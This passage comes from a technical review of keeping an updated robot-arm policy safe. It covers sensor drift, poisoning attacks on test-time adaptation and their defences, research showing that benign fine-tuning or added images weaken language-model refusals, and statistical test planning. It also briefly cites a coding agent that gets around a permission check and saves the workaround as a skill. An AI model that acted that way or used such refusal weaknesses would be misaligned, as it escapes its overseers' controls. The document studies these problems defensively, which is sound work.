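Human review takes staff time but can use evidence that no sensor records, such as the fact that a colleague replaced the cups yesterday. Aljumaily and colleagues compared response rules using invented penalties of 60 units for a missed attack and usually 3 for a review. Acting on the most likely cause led to an average penalty of 8.8 units per episode, about twice that of treating every alarm as an attack. Sending unclear cases to an analyst reduced the average to 3.2, and waiting six hours before deciding reduced it to 2.6, assuming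 no penalty for the wait. When every decision was made at the time of the alarm, the analyst had to review more than half of all abnormal episodes, so the rule works only where someone has time to do this.

### How ageing can pass for normal

Ageing is well documented in gas sensors. Their response to a gas changes over time, so a classifier trained on early recordings gradually receives different signals for the same gas. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes a dataset by Alexander Vergara and colleagues, who made 13,910 recordings of 16 metal-oxide sensors exposed to six gases over 36 months, with a five-month pause to let the sensors become contaminated. *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024) divides these recordings into ten successive batches to test methods that correct for the change,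 and notes that usually only the earliest data are labelled.

A model can also learn the sensors' ageing. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) examines a dataset in which the gases were not presented in random order, so slow changes in the sensors coincided with changes of gas. Even after subtracting each recording's starting level, the researchers could identify trials with certain gases from the signal's baseline alone. On the least affected recordings, classification was much worse than on the whole dataset, so earlier results were probably too optimistic. The arm's owner could make the same mistake by recording all the cups in the morning, when the sensors are cold, and all the pegs in the afternoon.

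Recalibration corrects many harmless changes but can hide a fault. Suppose the glue under a finger sensor is slowly failing and the reading with an empty gripper rises by 0.1 newtons a day. Software that resets the zero every morning removes the error, so no single day looks unusual. After a month it is subtracting 3 newtons, and the sensor may be close to coming loose. Recalibration can also hide a loss of sensitivity. If the sensor reports only half the true force, doubling its readings restores the average but doubles the noise, and the sensor still reaches its maximum output at the same raw value.

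The risk is greater when software recalibrates by matching recent readings to old ones without using a known weight. If a bad update has made the arm grip twice as hard, the software will halve the readings and the grip will look normal. The owner should log every correction, limit both the daily and the total change, and inspect the sensor when the total reaches its limit. A detector should also have access to the raw readings, because the corrected ones may no longer show the problem.

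### What happens when someone poisons the data

Poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that it later gives wrong answers. In test-time adaptation, this can cause wrong answers even on unaltered inputs, because all the inputs influence the same model. An adapting model can also collapse without an attacker, as the previous section described, but a few deliberately altered inputs can do much more damage than ordinary errors.

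*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on batches of 200 damaged ImageNet photographs. By altering 5% of a batch, attackers made the model give a chosen wrong answer for a chosen unaltered photograph in more than 92% of trials. Altering 10% raised the error rate on all the unaltered photographs from 43–48% to 70–79%. On an easier image set, a reliable attack required altering about 20% of the batch. The attackers had access to the model's parameters and the other images in the batch, which outsiders usually lack.

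*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who knew which adaptation method a model used but had no access to its parameters or outputs. In one case, ten altered inputs reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. Later clean data could largely repair the damage. One model reached about 66% accuracy after 500 clean inputs, whether it had first received 50 altered inputs or 500. When the clean inputs came first and 500 altered ones followed, accuracy was 44%. Clean data therefore gave little protection against later attacks, and a robot could cause an accident before it recovered.

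Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies overstated the danger. In their experiments, attackers knew the original model but could not see its current parameters or other users' inputs, and supplied only part of the data. On one set of small images, the most damaging attack raised the error rate of Tent, the method that makes a model more certain of its answers, from 20% to 74%. The error rate of CoTTA, which learns from a slowly averaged copy of itself, never rose above 21%. On ImageNet photographs, however, one attack raised CoTTA's error rate from 63% to 72%.

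The same researchers added defences to Tent one at a time. The table shows error rates on the small images under two attacks, one designed to produce confident wrong answers and the other uncertain answers. Without an attack, Tent's error rate was about 20%, and the unadapted network's was 44%.

| Defences | Confident wrong answers | Uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 74% |
| Skip uncertain inputs | 46% | 36% |
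| Also require consistent answers for altered copies of each image | 24% | 20% |
| Also average the weights slowly | 20% | 20% |

Skipping uncertain inputs did little against the attack that produced confident errors, while the combination worked well against both. In the long tests described earlier, however, slowly updated teachers still accumulated their students' mistakes, so slow averaging may help against a short attack but not keep a model stable for months.

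Other defences change how the network processes a batch. *MedBN* (2024) replaces averages with medians in the normalisation layers, so a few extreme inputs have less influence. This cannot help much if most of the inputs are bad. In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) found that using medians did not improve Tent's average accuracy on one dataset when every input was altered.

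One defence makes four altered copies of each image, discards the version that agrees least with the others and combines the remaining answers. With every input under attack, it raised Tent's average accuracy from 28% to 80%, while accuracy on clean data fell by less than one point. On a harder dataset, accuracy on clean data fell by up to about five points. The method also has to process five versions of each image, and an attack designed with knowledge of the defence still broke it.

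Simple image compression did almost as well in these tests, at 76%, although Cong and colleagues had found it ineffective. The disagreement may arise because Cong and colleagues allowed alterations up to four times as large and attacked a different adaptation method. In their study, the only defence that prevented the damage was training the original model on altered images, but this lowered its normal accuracy and made each round of training take about 13 times as long. No defence has held up in every test. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reports that neither filtering uncertain inputs nor using medians stopped a newer attack, and that slow averaging only partly helped.

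All these experiments used image classifiers, mostly with inputs from many users. A single robot arm on a workbench is less exposed to attack, because an attacker would need access to the arm, its network or the objects it handles. A fleet of robots that updates one shared policy is closer to what the studies tested. Even without an attacker, a broken sensor can fill the data with errors. At ten readings a second, a stuck sensor fills a batch of 64 readings in 6.4 seconds, and the median of that batch is the stuck value.

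### What to do with a flagged reading

The arm can respond cautiously before anyone knows what caused an unfamiliar input, for example by moving more slowly, lowering its force limit or stopping to ask for help. This is sensible when a mistake could injure someone, but false alarms then slow the work. If each of the 2,880 false alarms caused a five-second pause, the arm would stand still for four hours of its eight-hour shift.

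The safest choice for learning is to store the data and leave the policy unchanged. Besides the usual log entries, the computer should save the raw reading, the camera images and the sensor's temperature so an engineer can investigate later. Storing the data also preserves unusual inputs that a strict filter might discard. The screening in *SoTTA* keeps high-confidence inputs, which protects the model from noise but could also exclude the first jam the arm's sensor detects. That recording may be the most useful one of the day once someone confirms that the sensor was working.

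A third option is to train a separate copy on the flagged data, as in the offline update loop, so that any damage stays in the copy unless the copy passes its tests. Those tests must not rely on the suspect sensor alone. If a finger always reads 3 newtons too low, a copy trained and tested on those readings could score well while gripping too hard. The finger should therefore be checked against the known weight before training starts.

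It is reasonable for an agent to learn from an unfamiliar input immediately only when the cause is clear, the correction is small and the software can undo it. Suppose the force sensor in a robot arm's gripper warms up and reads 0.2 newtons while the cameras and motor currents show that the gripper is empty. The software could subtract the 0.2 newtons immediately, as long as the total correction stays within a fixed limit. A sudden jump of 4 newtons while the arm is gripping a cup meets none of these conditions, so the arm should put the cup down and store the recording.

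## Changes in behaviour that nobody intended

An update can make the arm better at the intended task and still change how it behaves in situations nobody measured. Some of these changes are lost skills, which replay can largely prevent. Safety behaviour is harder to protect because much of it is avoiding actions, such as pressing hard on a hand, and ordinary recordings contain few examples of such restraint.

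### How better peg insertion can create a hazard

Suppose the arm's camera-only policy pushes with at most 8 newtons when a peg jams. An engineer records 200 demonstrations in which a person frees jammed pegs by pushing with up to 18 newtons, and trains the policy on them with force readings. Insertion success rises from 70% to 90%. (All these figures are invented.)

In all those recordings, the resistance came from a peg. The policy may have learned to push harder only when a peg jams, or whenever anything resists, and both rules fit the data equally well. If a person's hand is between the gripper and the bench, a policy that learned the broader rule would press on it with 18 newtons instead of 8. That force would not trigger an emergency stop set at 20 newtons, the limit in the MuSe trials.

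The owner wants training to

minimise L_peg(θ) subject to F_hand(θ) ≤ F_hand(θ₀)

where L_peg is the error on the peg demonstrations, F_hand is the greatest force the arm would apply to a hand, and θ₀ is the old policy. Actual training minimises only L_peg. The same parameters determine both quantities, so lowering one can raise the other. Replaying old recordings doesn't supply the missing constraint if no hand appears in them. Ordinary testing may miss the change too. If a hand gets in the way once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 200 attempts has an 82% chance of including no such contact.

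Training on movements can also weaken knowledge that would help the arm recognise a hazard. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe how teaching a vision-language model to produce robot actions often weakens its existing ability to reason and to understand images and text.

### What happened when language models gained vision

The first measurements of this problem came from chat models. Developers train these models, mostly on text, to refuse harmful requests. To add vision, they attach an image encoder and train the combined network on questions about pictures, much as an engineer would add force sensing to the arm.

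In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same text-only prompts before and after vision training. The table shows how often Vicuna-7B and its vision-trained version, LLaVA-1.5, answered instead of refusing. The last column covers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot" a photo.

| Model | Harmful instructions | Unsafe questions | Harmless questions that sound unsafe |
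|---|---|---|---|
| Before vision training | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| After vision training | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| After vision training on cleaned data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% |

An automatic filter found 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's vision training data, but removing them restored only a small part of the lost safety. The model had become more willing to answer questions in general, so it refused fewer harmless questions but also answered more dangerous ones. An owner who checked only for needless refusals would have seen an improvement, even though the model's average score on general helpfulness tests fell from 55.5 to 49.0.

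Training fewer weights with LoRA was not safer than training all of them. After LoRA training on the original data, LLaVA answered 10.6% of the harmful instructions. On the cleaned data, LoRA and full training gave similar results. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a few bad examples.

A new input can also weaken a model's refusals even when its weights stay the same. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) paired harmful questions with harmless pictures that were not needed to answer them. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the questions with their pictures, 56.9% with a blank image and 1.9% with no image. The difference was smaller on a second set of prompts designed to get around safety training, where it gave unsafe answers to 21.5% with pictures and 12.7% without.

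The blank image contains no harmful content, so it must affect the model in some other way. Liu and colleagues found that adding any image moved the network's internal signals away from the region that text produces, where the safety training took place. They corrected the signals h for a question with a picture by adding back the shift:

h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h_text comes from the question alone, h_blank comes from the question with a meaningless image, and α sets the strength of the correction. The correction cut unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2% without further training, so the network had evidently kept its ability to refuse. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 68.0% to 66.1%.

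Newer models have the same weakness. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell by an average of 31.61% across four open models when the requests combined text and images. The refusal rates of Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-V, two of the models that refused most reliably, fell from about 80% to below 50%. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026), models that accept several kinds of input refused about 97% of harmful requests in a single modality but fewer than 80% of those that combined modalities.

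### Harmless audio can weaken refusals

Audio models make it easier to isolate the effects of training, because developers usually freeze the audio encoder. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers. They then played the models harmful requests in a synthetic voice and used a classifier to count harmful replies.

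The researchers suspected that some harmless recordings would do more damage than others. They turned each recording into a vector e and measured its distance to the nearest harmful request:

d_min(i) = minⱼ (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ)

where i is a harmless recording, j runs over the harmful requests and every vector has length 1. Training Kimi-Audio on the quarter of the recordings whose words were closest to harmful requests raised its harmful replies from 4.6% to 87.1%. That is the worst case. A random quarter raised the rate to only 5.4%, although a random three quarters raised it to 32.7%. In another model, Audio Flamingo 3, random selections raised it from 7.7% to between 13.9% and 24.6%.

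The form of the data mattered as well as the content. Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful replies to 20.2% of requests after training on one set of recordings, but to 2.1% after training on written transcripts of the same recordings. For Qwen2.5-Omni the pattern was reversed, with 9.4% after audio and 16.4% after text. An engineer therefore can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another, even when both are trained on the same examples.

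Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. They compared the models' internal signals for requests that the original model had refused and requests it had answered, and found that training weakened the difference in the later layers. This is weak evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the comparison includes only one answered request. Stronger evidence is that a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought harmful replies close to zero on one of the two test sets. Training on the recordings furthest from harmful requests also kept Audio Flamingo 3 safe, but Qwen2.5-Omni still became less safe.

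Freezing the camera encoder would therefore protect the workbench arm's safety behaviour no better than it protects its old skills.

### Robot policies apply new skills in the wrong place

A robot policy can become more dangerous by becoming more capable, even if it loses no safety training. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need the same movement but differ in whether the robot should do it, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a hot stove. They trained four policies on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As training went on, the policies succeeded more often at both the safe tasks and the hazardous versions.

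The team repeated the test with the policy π₀ on a real Franka arm, running 100 trials for each instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, and a person held an emergency stop. The table shows how often the arm completed each task, first after training on safe tasks and then after training that included refusals.

| Task | Safe version | Hazardous version | Safe version, with refusals | Hazardous version, with refusals |
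|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average of five tasks | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

A clumsy robot can look careful because it completes few hazardous tasks. In simulation, π₀ completed 33% of the hazardous tasks but reached the point just before harm in 61%. It often failed because it dropped or misaligned the object. Further training on safe tasks might fix these errors and turn near misses into accidents.

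The experiment shows, as the peg example predicts, that a policy will carry a learned movement into a hazardous setting if nothing in its training teaches it to stop. It doesn't demonstrate a loss of safety behaviour, because there was no evidence before the training that these policies could refuse.

Chen and colleagues generated an equal number of recordings to teach refusal. In these, the robot heard a hazardous instruction, approached the objects and returned to its starting position. In simulation, this reduced the rate at which π₀ completed hazardous tasks from 33% to 4% without lowering its average success on safe tasks. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked and sounded alike.

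The arm's engineer could do something similar by adding demonstrations in which the gripper meets a foam hand and backs away. But a foam hand wedged under a peg may at first produce nearly the same force readings as a jam. The policy might also learn to avoid the foam's colour, so the demonstrations would need hands that vary in material and appearance, some partly hidden from the cameras.

### What the evidence says about robot updates

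In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that every update to a deployed robot policy risks "safety drift", in which behaviour that used to be safe gets worse without anyone noticing until something fails. They call for small sets of safety tests to run after updates, training methods that preserve safety-critical behaviour, and monitoring while the robot is in use.

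The survey gives no measurements of a deployed policy before and after an update. It cites two studies for the warning, but elsewhere it says that one shows policies are sensitive to altered inputs and the other shows agents can notice a hazard and still fail to plan around it. A policy can have either problem without any update, so the warning is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. The audio experiments show that harmless training can remove refusals, and *HazardArena* shows that robot training can spread a skill to hazardous tasks. Nobody has yet shown how often either happens when a working robot gains a sensor.

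### Protecting safety through successive updates

The simplest protection is to mix examples of safe behaviour into every update, as Chen and colleagues did. This requires suitable examples and can make a model too cautious. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that language models trained on too many safety examples began to reject harmless requests. Similarly, an overcautious robot arm might respond to every tight peg as if a hand were trapped.

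Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoid the need for safety examples by leaving out the training samples most likely to do damage. For each sample, they calculate the size of the gradient:

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)‖

where xᵢ is the input, yᵢ the desired answer and θ the current parameters. Gᵢ is large when the sample pulls the model strongly away from what it does now. In each batch, the method discards samples with unusually high or low error, then trains on the 20% of the batch with gradients closest to the median size.

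The team trained three language models on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, arithmetic, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models complied with, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of samples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
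| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate, non-overlapping LoRA updates | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium-sized gradients only | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selecting by gradient size preserved the most safety on all three models, but some was still lost. Qwen2.5 had complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before any of this training. Results varied widely between stages. Average task scores were about two points higher than with ordinary training on Qwen2.5 and four points higher on Qwen3, but barely changed on Llama. The method needed 51% more computation. Choosing the smallest gradients instead was safer still but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

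This method may work poorly with a new sensor. A camera-only policy makes its largest errors when a peg jams, so recordings of jams will tend to have large gradients. The filter could discard these recordings, even though jams are the reason the engineer collected the sensor readings. Bach and colleagues tested only text models, where many of the large gradients arose because the model's answers were long and those in the data were short.

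Another approach keeps all the samples but removes the harmful part of each update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, calculate the gradients of a few reference tasks and treat these as protected directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, an update with gradient g becomes

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

For example, if the gradient g is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 4). The model can still learn, but to a first approximation, a small step no longer changes the reference error.

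Sun and colleagues protected general abilities while training a model to be safer, which is the reverse of what the arm needs. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training raised a score for refusing harmful requests from 44.8 to 90.5 but lowered instruction-following from 64.3 to 57.3. With projection, the refusal score rose to 87.4, about three points less, and instruction-following fell only to 63.0. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training and over four hours when 10,000 general examples were mixed in instead.

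An engineer could reverse the roles by taking the protected directions from recordings of gentle contact and projecting the peg-training updates away from them. This might work, but the experiment didn't test it, and the protection would cover only the behaviour in those recordings. The protection also weakens as training proceeds. In one experiment, a score for factual accuracy ended at 1.5 when the researchers never recalculated the directions and 3.35 when they did so every five steps. If the policy already handles gentle contact almost perfectly, the gradient there is too close to zero to give a reliable direction.

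### Drift without any change in the weights

An agent's behaviour can also change because of what it stores. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes how this could happen in groups of language-model agents that work together for a long time. Their earlier outputs remain in the conversation or in shared memory and become part of later inputs. The agents can then imitate an earlier answer that was needlessly long or biased, and old, irrelevant material can crowd out relevant information.

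The paper's figures all come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, such as financial analysis and report generation. Rath calculated an index of how stable the agents' behaviour remained. Task success was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for those that had drifted, and signs of drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task, but the index counts interventions, so part of that increase follows from how Rath defined drift. The figures illustrate a possible mechanism but don't measure how often or how badly deployed agents drift.

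Long-term memory does not have to make drift worse. In the same simulation, systems with a structured memory kept 21% more of their stability than those that relied on the conversation alone. What the agent stores probably matters more than whether it has a memory. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that an agent can save a successful strategy without recording the conditions that made it safe. Their example is a coding agent that gets around a permission check to repair a program, then saves the workaround as a general skill.

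The workbench arm could make the same mistake if a planning program kept notes on past jobs. After a night shift with nobody nearby, the program might record that pressing hard frees jammed pegs. The next day, it could tell the policy to press hard while someone is reaching across the bench. The Tactile-VLA policy, for example, pressed about twice as hard for the word "hard" as for "softly". Comparing the policy's weights before and after the night shift would show no difference. The note should therefore record that the bench was empty, and the planning program should use it only when a separate sensor confirms that the bench is empty again.

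## Testing the agent after an update

Before a retrained policy is deployed, its developers must decide how much of their old evidence still applies to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Towards Safe World Models* which earlier safety claims carry over to a changed system and which must be established again. Their survey covers world models, learned models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, much as MuSe predicts images and forces.

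### Which earlier results still count

A test result from before the update still holds if the update changed nothing the result depended on. The table applies this rule to the workbench arm after an engineer retrained its policy to use force.

| Claim about the old version | What it depends on | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency stop halts the arm within a set distance | A separate program, the brakes, the arm's speed and its load | Still counts if all of these are the same |
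| The wrist camera's position is known | The camera mount | Still counts if the new fingers did not shift the camera |
| The arm picks up 90% of cups | The policy's parameters | Needs new attempts |
| Each command is ready within 100 milliseconds | The computing time of the whole policy | Needs a new measurement, because the force encoder adds work |
| The arm pushes with at most 8 newtons when a peg jams | The policy and the force controller | Needs new attempts, and a new limit if the arm is now meant to push harder |

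Timing is easy to overlook. If the larger policy reacts 50 milliseconds later, a gripper moving at 0.2 metres a second travels another 10 millimetres before it responds. Li and colleagues write in their survey of robot policy safety that a correct safety decision can be useless if extra computation delays it.

After an update, the engineer needs a complete list of what changed. Wang and colleagues treat the system under test as a combination of weights, adapters, update data, stored memories, planner, alarm thresholds, controller and safety rules. They recommend finalizing this list before testing begins. If someone then makes the controller stiffer, the force tests no longer apply, even though the policy hasn't changed.

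These recommendations are sensible but largely untested. Wang and colleagues found that most studies examine a single detector, controller switch or release, and they found little direct evidence on systems that change repeatedly.

### A test plan for the arm

The plan below uses invented numbers. It assumes three old tasks (picking up cups, inserting pegs and wiping) and one new task, freeing jammed pegs.

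| Test | Attempts | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, force sensors working | 300 | Good evidence that no task has lost 15 points or more |
| Old tasks, force sensors off | 150 | About as good as the camera-only policy |
| Old tasks, faulty force readings | 150 | The arm finishes or stops, and never exceeds 20 newtons |
| Freeing jammed pegs | 100 | At least 80 successes |
| Pressing on a foam block | 300 | No force above 20 newtons |
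| A foam hand in the way | 300 | No force above 8 newtons |

The original policy also repeats the 300 attempts at old tasks, alternating with the updated policy so that any change in the room or the pegs affects both. This brings the total to 1,600 attempts, which take about 27 hours at one a minute.

Testers can simulate faulty readings with the stuck and replayed signals described earlier, and add reversed and delayed ones. A separate force gauge under the foam should measure the pressure, so that the result doesn't depend on the finger sensors. The foam hands should differ from those used in training. Testers should run some of the attempts at old tasks under different lighting, since Ruiz and colleagues found that a policy can pass its usual tests and fail when the scene changes.

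Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for ordinary conditions, natural changes, rare hazards and deliberate attacks. A single average could hide a dangerous failure among hundreds of easy successes. They also recommend setting the requirements before anyone sees the final results. Task success and safety need separate scores, because an arm that stops at every touch would pass all the force tests without completing any tasks.

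The test must count the events that could cause harm. If the gripper touches the foam hand in only 30 of the 300 attempts, the test contains 30 dangerous contacts, and the other 270 attempts provide almost no information about how hard the arm would press.

### How many attempts a claim needs

Suppose the arm passes all 300 foam-hand attempts. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

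p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An agent that passes all 300 attempts could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%, or one hard push in every 100 contacts. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 50 hours of testing. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts, or three weeks of continuous testing.

Comparing two versions is harder because chance affects both scores. In the MuSe experiment, the policy with force inserted 13 of 15 pegs and the one trained without it inserted 9. If the two policies were equally good, chance alone would divide the 22 successes at least this unevenly 21% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, so this result is weak evidence that force helped. A large loss of skill is much easier to see. Without replay, MuSe inserted 2 of 15 old pegs instead of 10, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of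 the time.

A common formula for the number of attempts that each version needs is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The factor 7.85 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. For success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 353. *Physical AI*, using a slightly more exact version, gives 356. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

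With 100 attempts per version, the arm's testers would probably notice a fall from 90% to 75% on one task, but they would miss a fall from 90% to 85% about four times in five. A worse version can therefore pass a requirement of "no significant decline" because it was tested too little. It is safer to require evidence that the success rate has not fallen by more than a stated amount. If both versions really succeed 90% of the time, 100 attempts each will usually rule out a fall of 15 percentage points. Ruling out a fall of 5 points takes about 445 attempts each.

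### Related attempts and early stopping

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be related because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. In the simulated industrial robot tasks described in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), for example, each job starts from whatever the earlier jobs left behind, so the paper recommends counting whole runs or explicitly accounting for the links between jobs.

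The loss of information can be large. If each run contains m attempts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, n attempts are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose testers make 300 foam-hand attempts in ten runs of 30, without changing the hand's position during a run. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 77, and a perfect score leaves a failure rate of about 4% plausible. Moving the hand after every attempt would cost little and make the test much stronger.

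Testers may also want to stop early when the result looks clear, or add attempts when it doesn't, but an ordinary significance test does not allow this. If two versions are equally good and testers check for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of wrongly finding one rises to about 14%.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, present a test for comparing two policies that remains valid when the tester checks the results after every pair of attempts. The tester chooses the permitted error rate and the maximum number of attempts in advance. After each pair, the tester uses only the two success counts and the number of attempts so far to either conclude that one policy is better or run another pair. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a decision. The test needed up to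 32% fewer attempts than earlier sequential tests. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to measures other than success and failure. For the arm, the score could include how much of a table it wiped.

Early stopping saves the most time when an update is clearly good or clearly bad. It can't shorten the foam-hand test much, because showing that failures are rare takes a long record without a failure.

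### When the testing repeats

A test that is good enough for one update may be too weak for a long series. Suppose a test lets a harmful update through 5% of the time. If an arm's makers submit 20 harmful updates over several years, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The same happens if an engineer retrains a bad update with different random seeds until a version passes. The log should therefore include every attempt, not only the successful one.

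To keep the total risk across 20 updates at 5%, the makers can allow each update a risk of 0.25%. For the foam-hand test, this raises the number of failure-free attempts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate from about 300 to about 600.

Too many checks can also block good updates. If 20 independent checks each wrongly fail a good update 5% of the time, the update has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Testers then feel pressure to explain failures away. They can avoid this by choosing in advance a few safety checks that every update must pass, and treating failures on the others as reasons to investigate.

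Small losses can also add up over many updates. If a rule allows each version to score one percentage point below the last, 30 updates can lower success from 90% to 60% without breaking it. Testers must therefore compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. For the arm, the baseline could be the original camera-only policy on old tasks and the first approved force policy on jammed pegs. Testers need to keep both policies in working order, along with the software that runs them.

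A fixed set of test objects can also become less useful. If engineers choose between versions by how well each handles the same ten pegs, they will gradually favour versions that suit those pegs. Wang and colleagues recommend combining unchanged tests with tests for newly discovered hazards. The unchanged tests let engineers compare versions, and the new ones reveal weaknesses nobody had thought to measure.

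### Updates that must pass a safety test

A learning algorithm can include the safety test itself. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, described a family of such algorithms, which they call Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of harm, g, that is zero or less when behaviour is acceptable, and a permitted risk, δ. The designer must build an algorithm that satisfies

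Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return an unacceptable policy in at most 5% of cases, counting over all the data sets it might have received.

The algorithm divides its data into two parts. It uses one part to search for a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test. It then uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's harm. If that limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

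The safety data is kept separate from the data used to search for candidates because a search tends to favour candidates that looked safe by luck. For the same reason, an engineer who keeps testing new candidates on the same safety data until one passes loses the safety guarantee.

Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes, in which a policy chooses the insulin dose before a meal. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made this more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it improved on the initial policy with one to five months of simulated data.

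For the arm, g could be the share of contacts above 15 newtons minus a permitted 5%. Suppose a candidate exceeds 15 newtons in 5 of 500 test contacts, or 1%. One of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the upper limit

0.01 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of contacts. With δ = 0.05 and m = 500, the limit is 6.5%, so the candidate fails. With the same 1% rate over 1,000 contacts, the limit is 4.9% and it passes.

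Other calculations give less cautious limits. For the 500 contacts, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would give a limit of about 2.1%. A method that assumes normally distributed averages gives 1.7%, but *Physical AI* warns that this approximation is unreliable for rates near zero. An earlier version of the research, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), found that strict algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical and recommended versions with approximate guarantees as a compromise. The exact calculation is a better compromise for the arm's yes-or-no outcomes.

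The diabetes data came from the initial policy, and the algorithm had to estimate how other policies would have done. A standard way is to give each recorded attempt the weight

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | xₜ) / π_old(aₜ | xₜ)

which compares how likely the two policies were to make the recorded choices. This works poorly for long robot movements. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to make each of 100 recorded movements, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and one attempt can dominate the whole estimate. The arm's makers would do better to test the candidate directly, behind a fence and with the emergency stop active.

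The guarantee applies only to harms that the user has defined. For example, a limit on force would not prevent the arm from throwing a cup. The guarantee also assumes that contacts in service resemble those in the test data. Each update has its own risk δ, so the risk still adds up over a long series of updates.

### What a proof about a network covers

A test samples inputs, but formal verification can cover infinitely many. It proves a statement of the form

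for every input x in a region φ, the output N(x) satisfies ψ

where N is the network and ψ is a limit on its output. A complete verifier either proves the statement or finds a real counterexample, provided it has enough time. Faster, incomplete methods sometimes reach no conclusion.

Consider a tiny network that turns a force reading f into a correction in millimetres:

N(f) = max(0, f) − max(0, f − 4)

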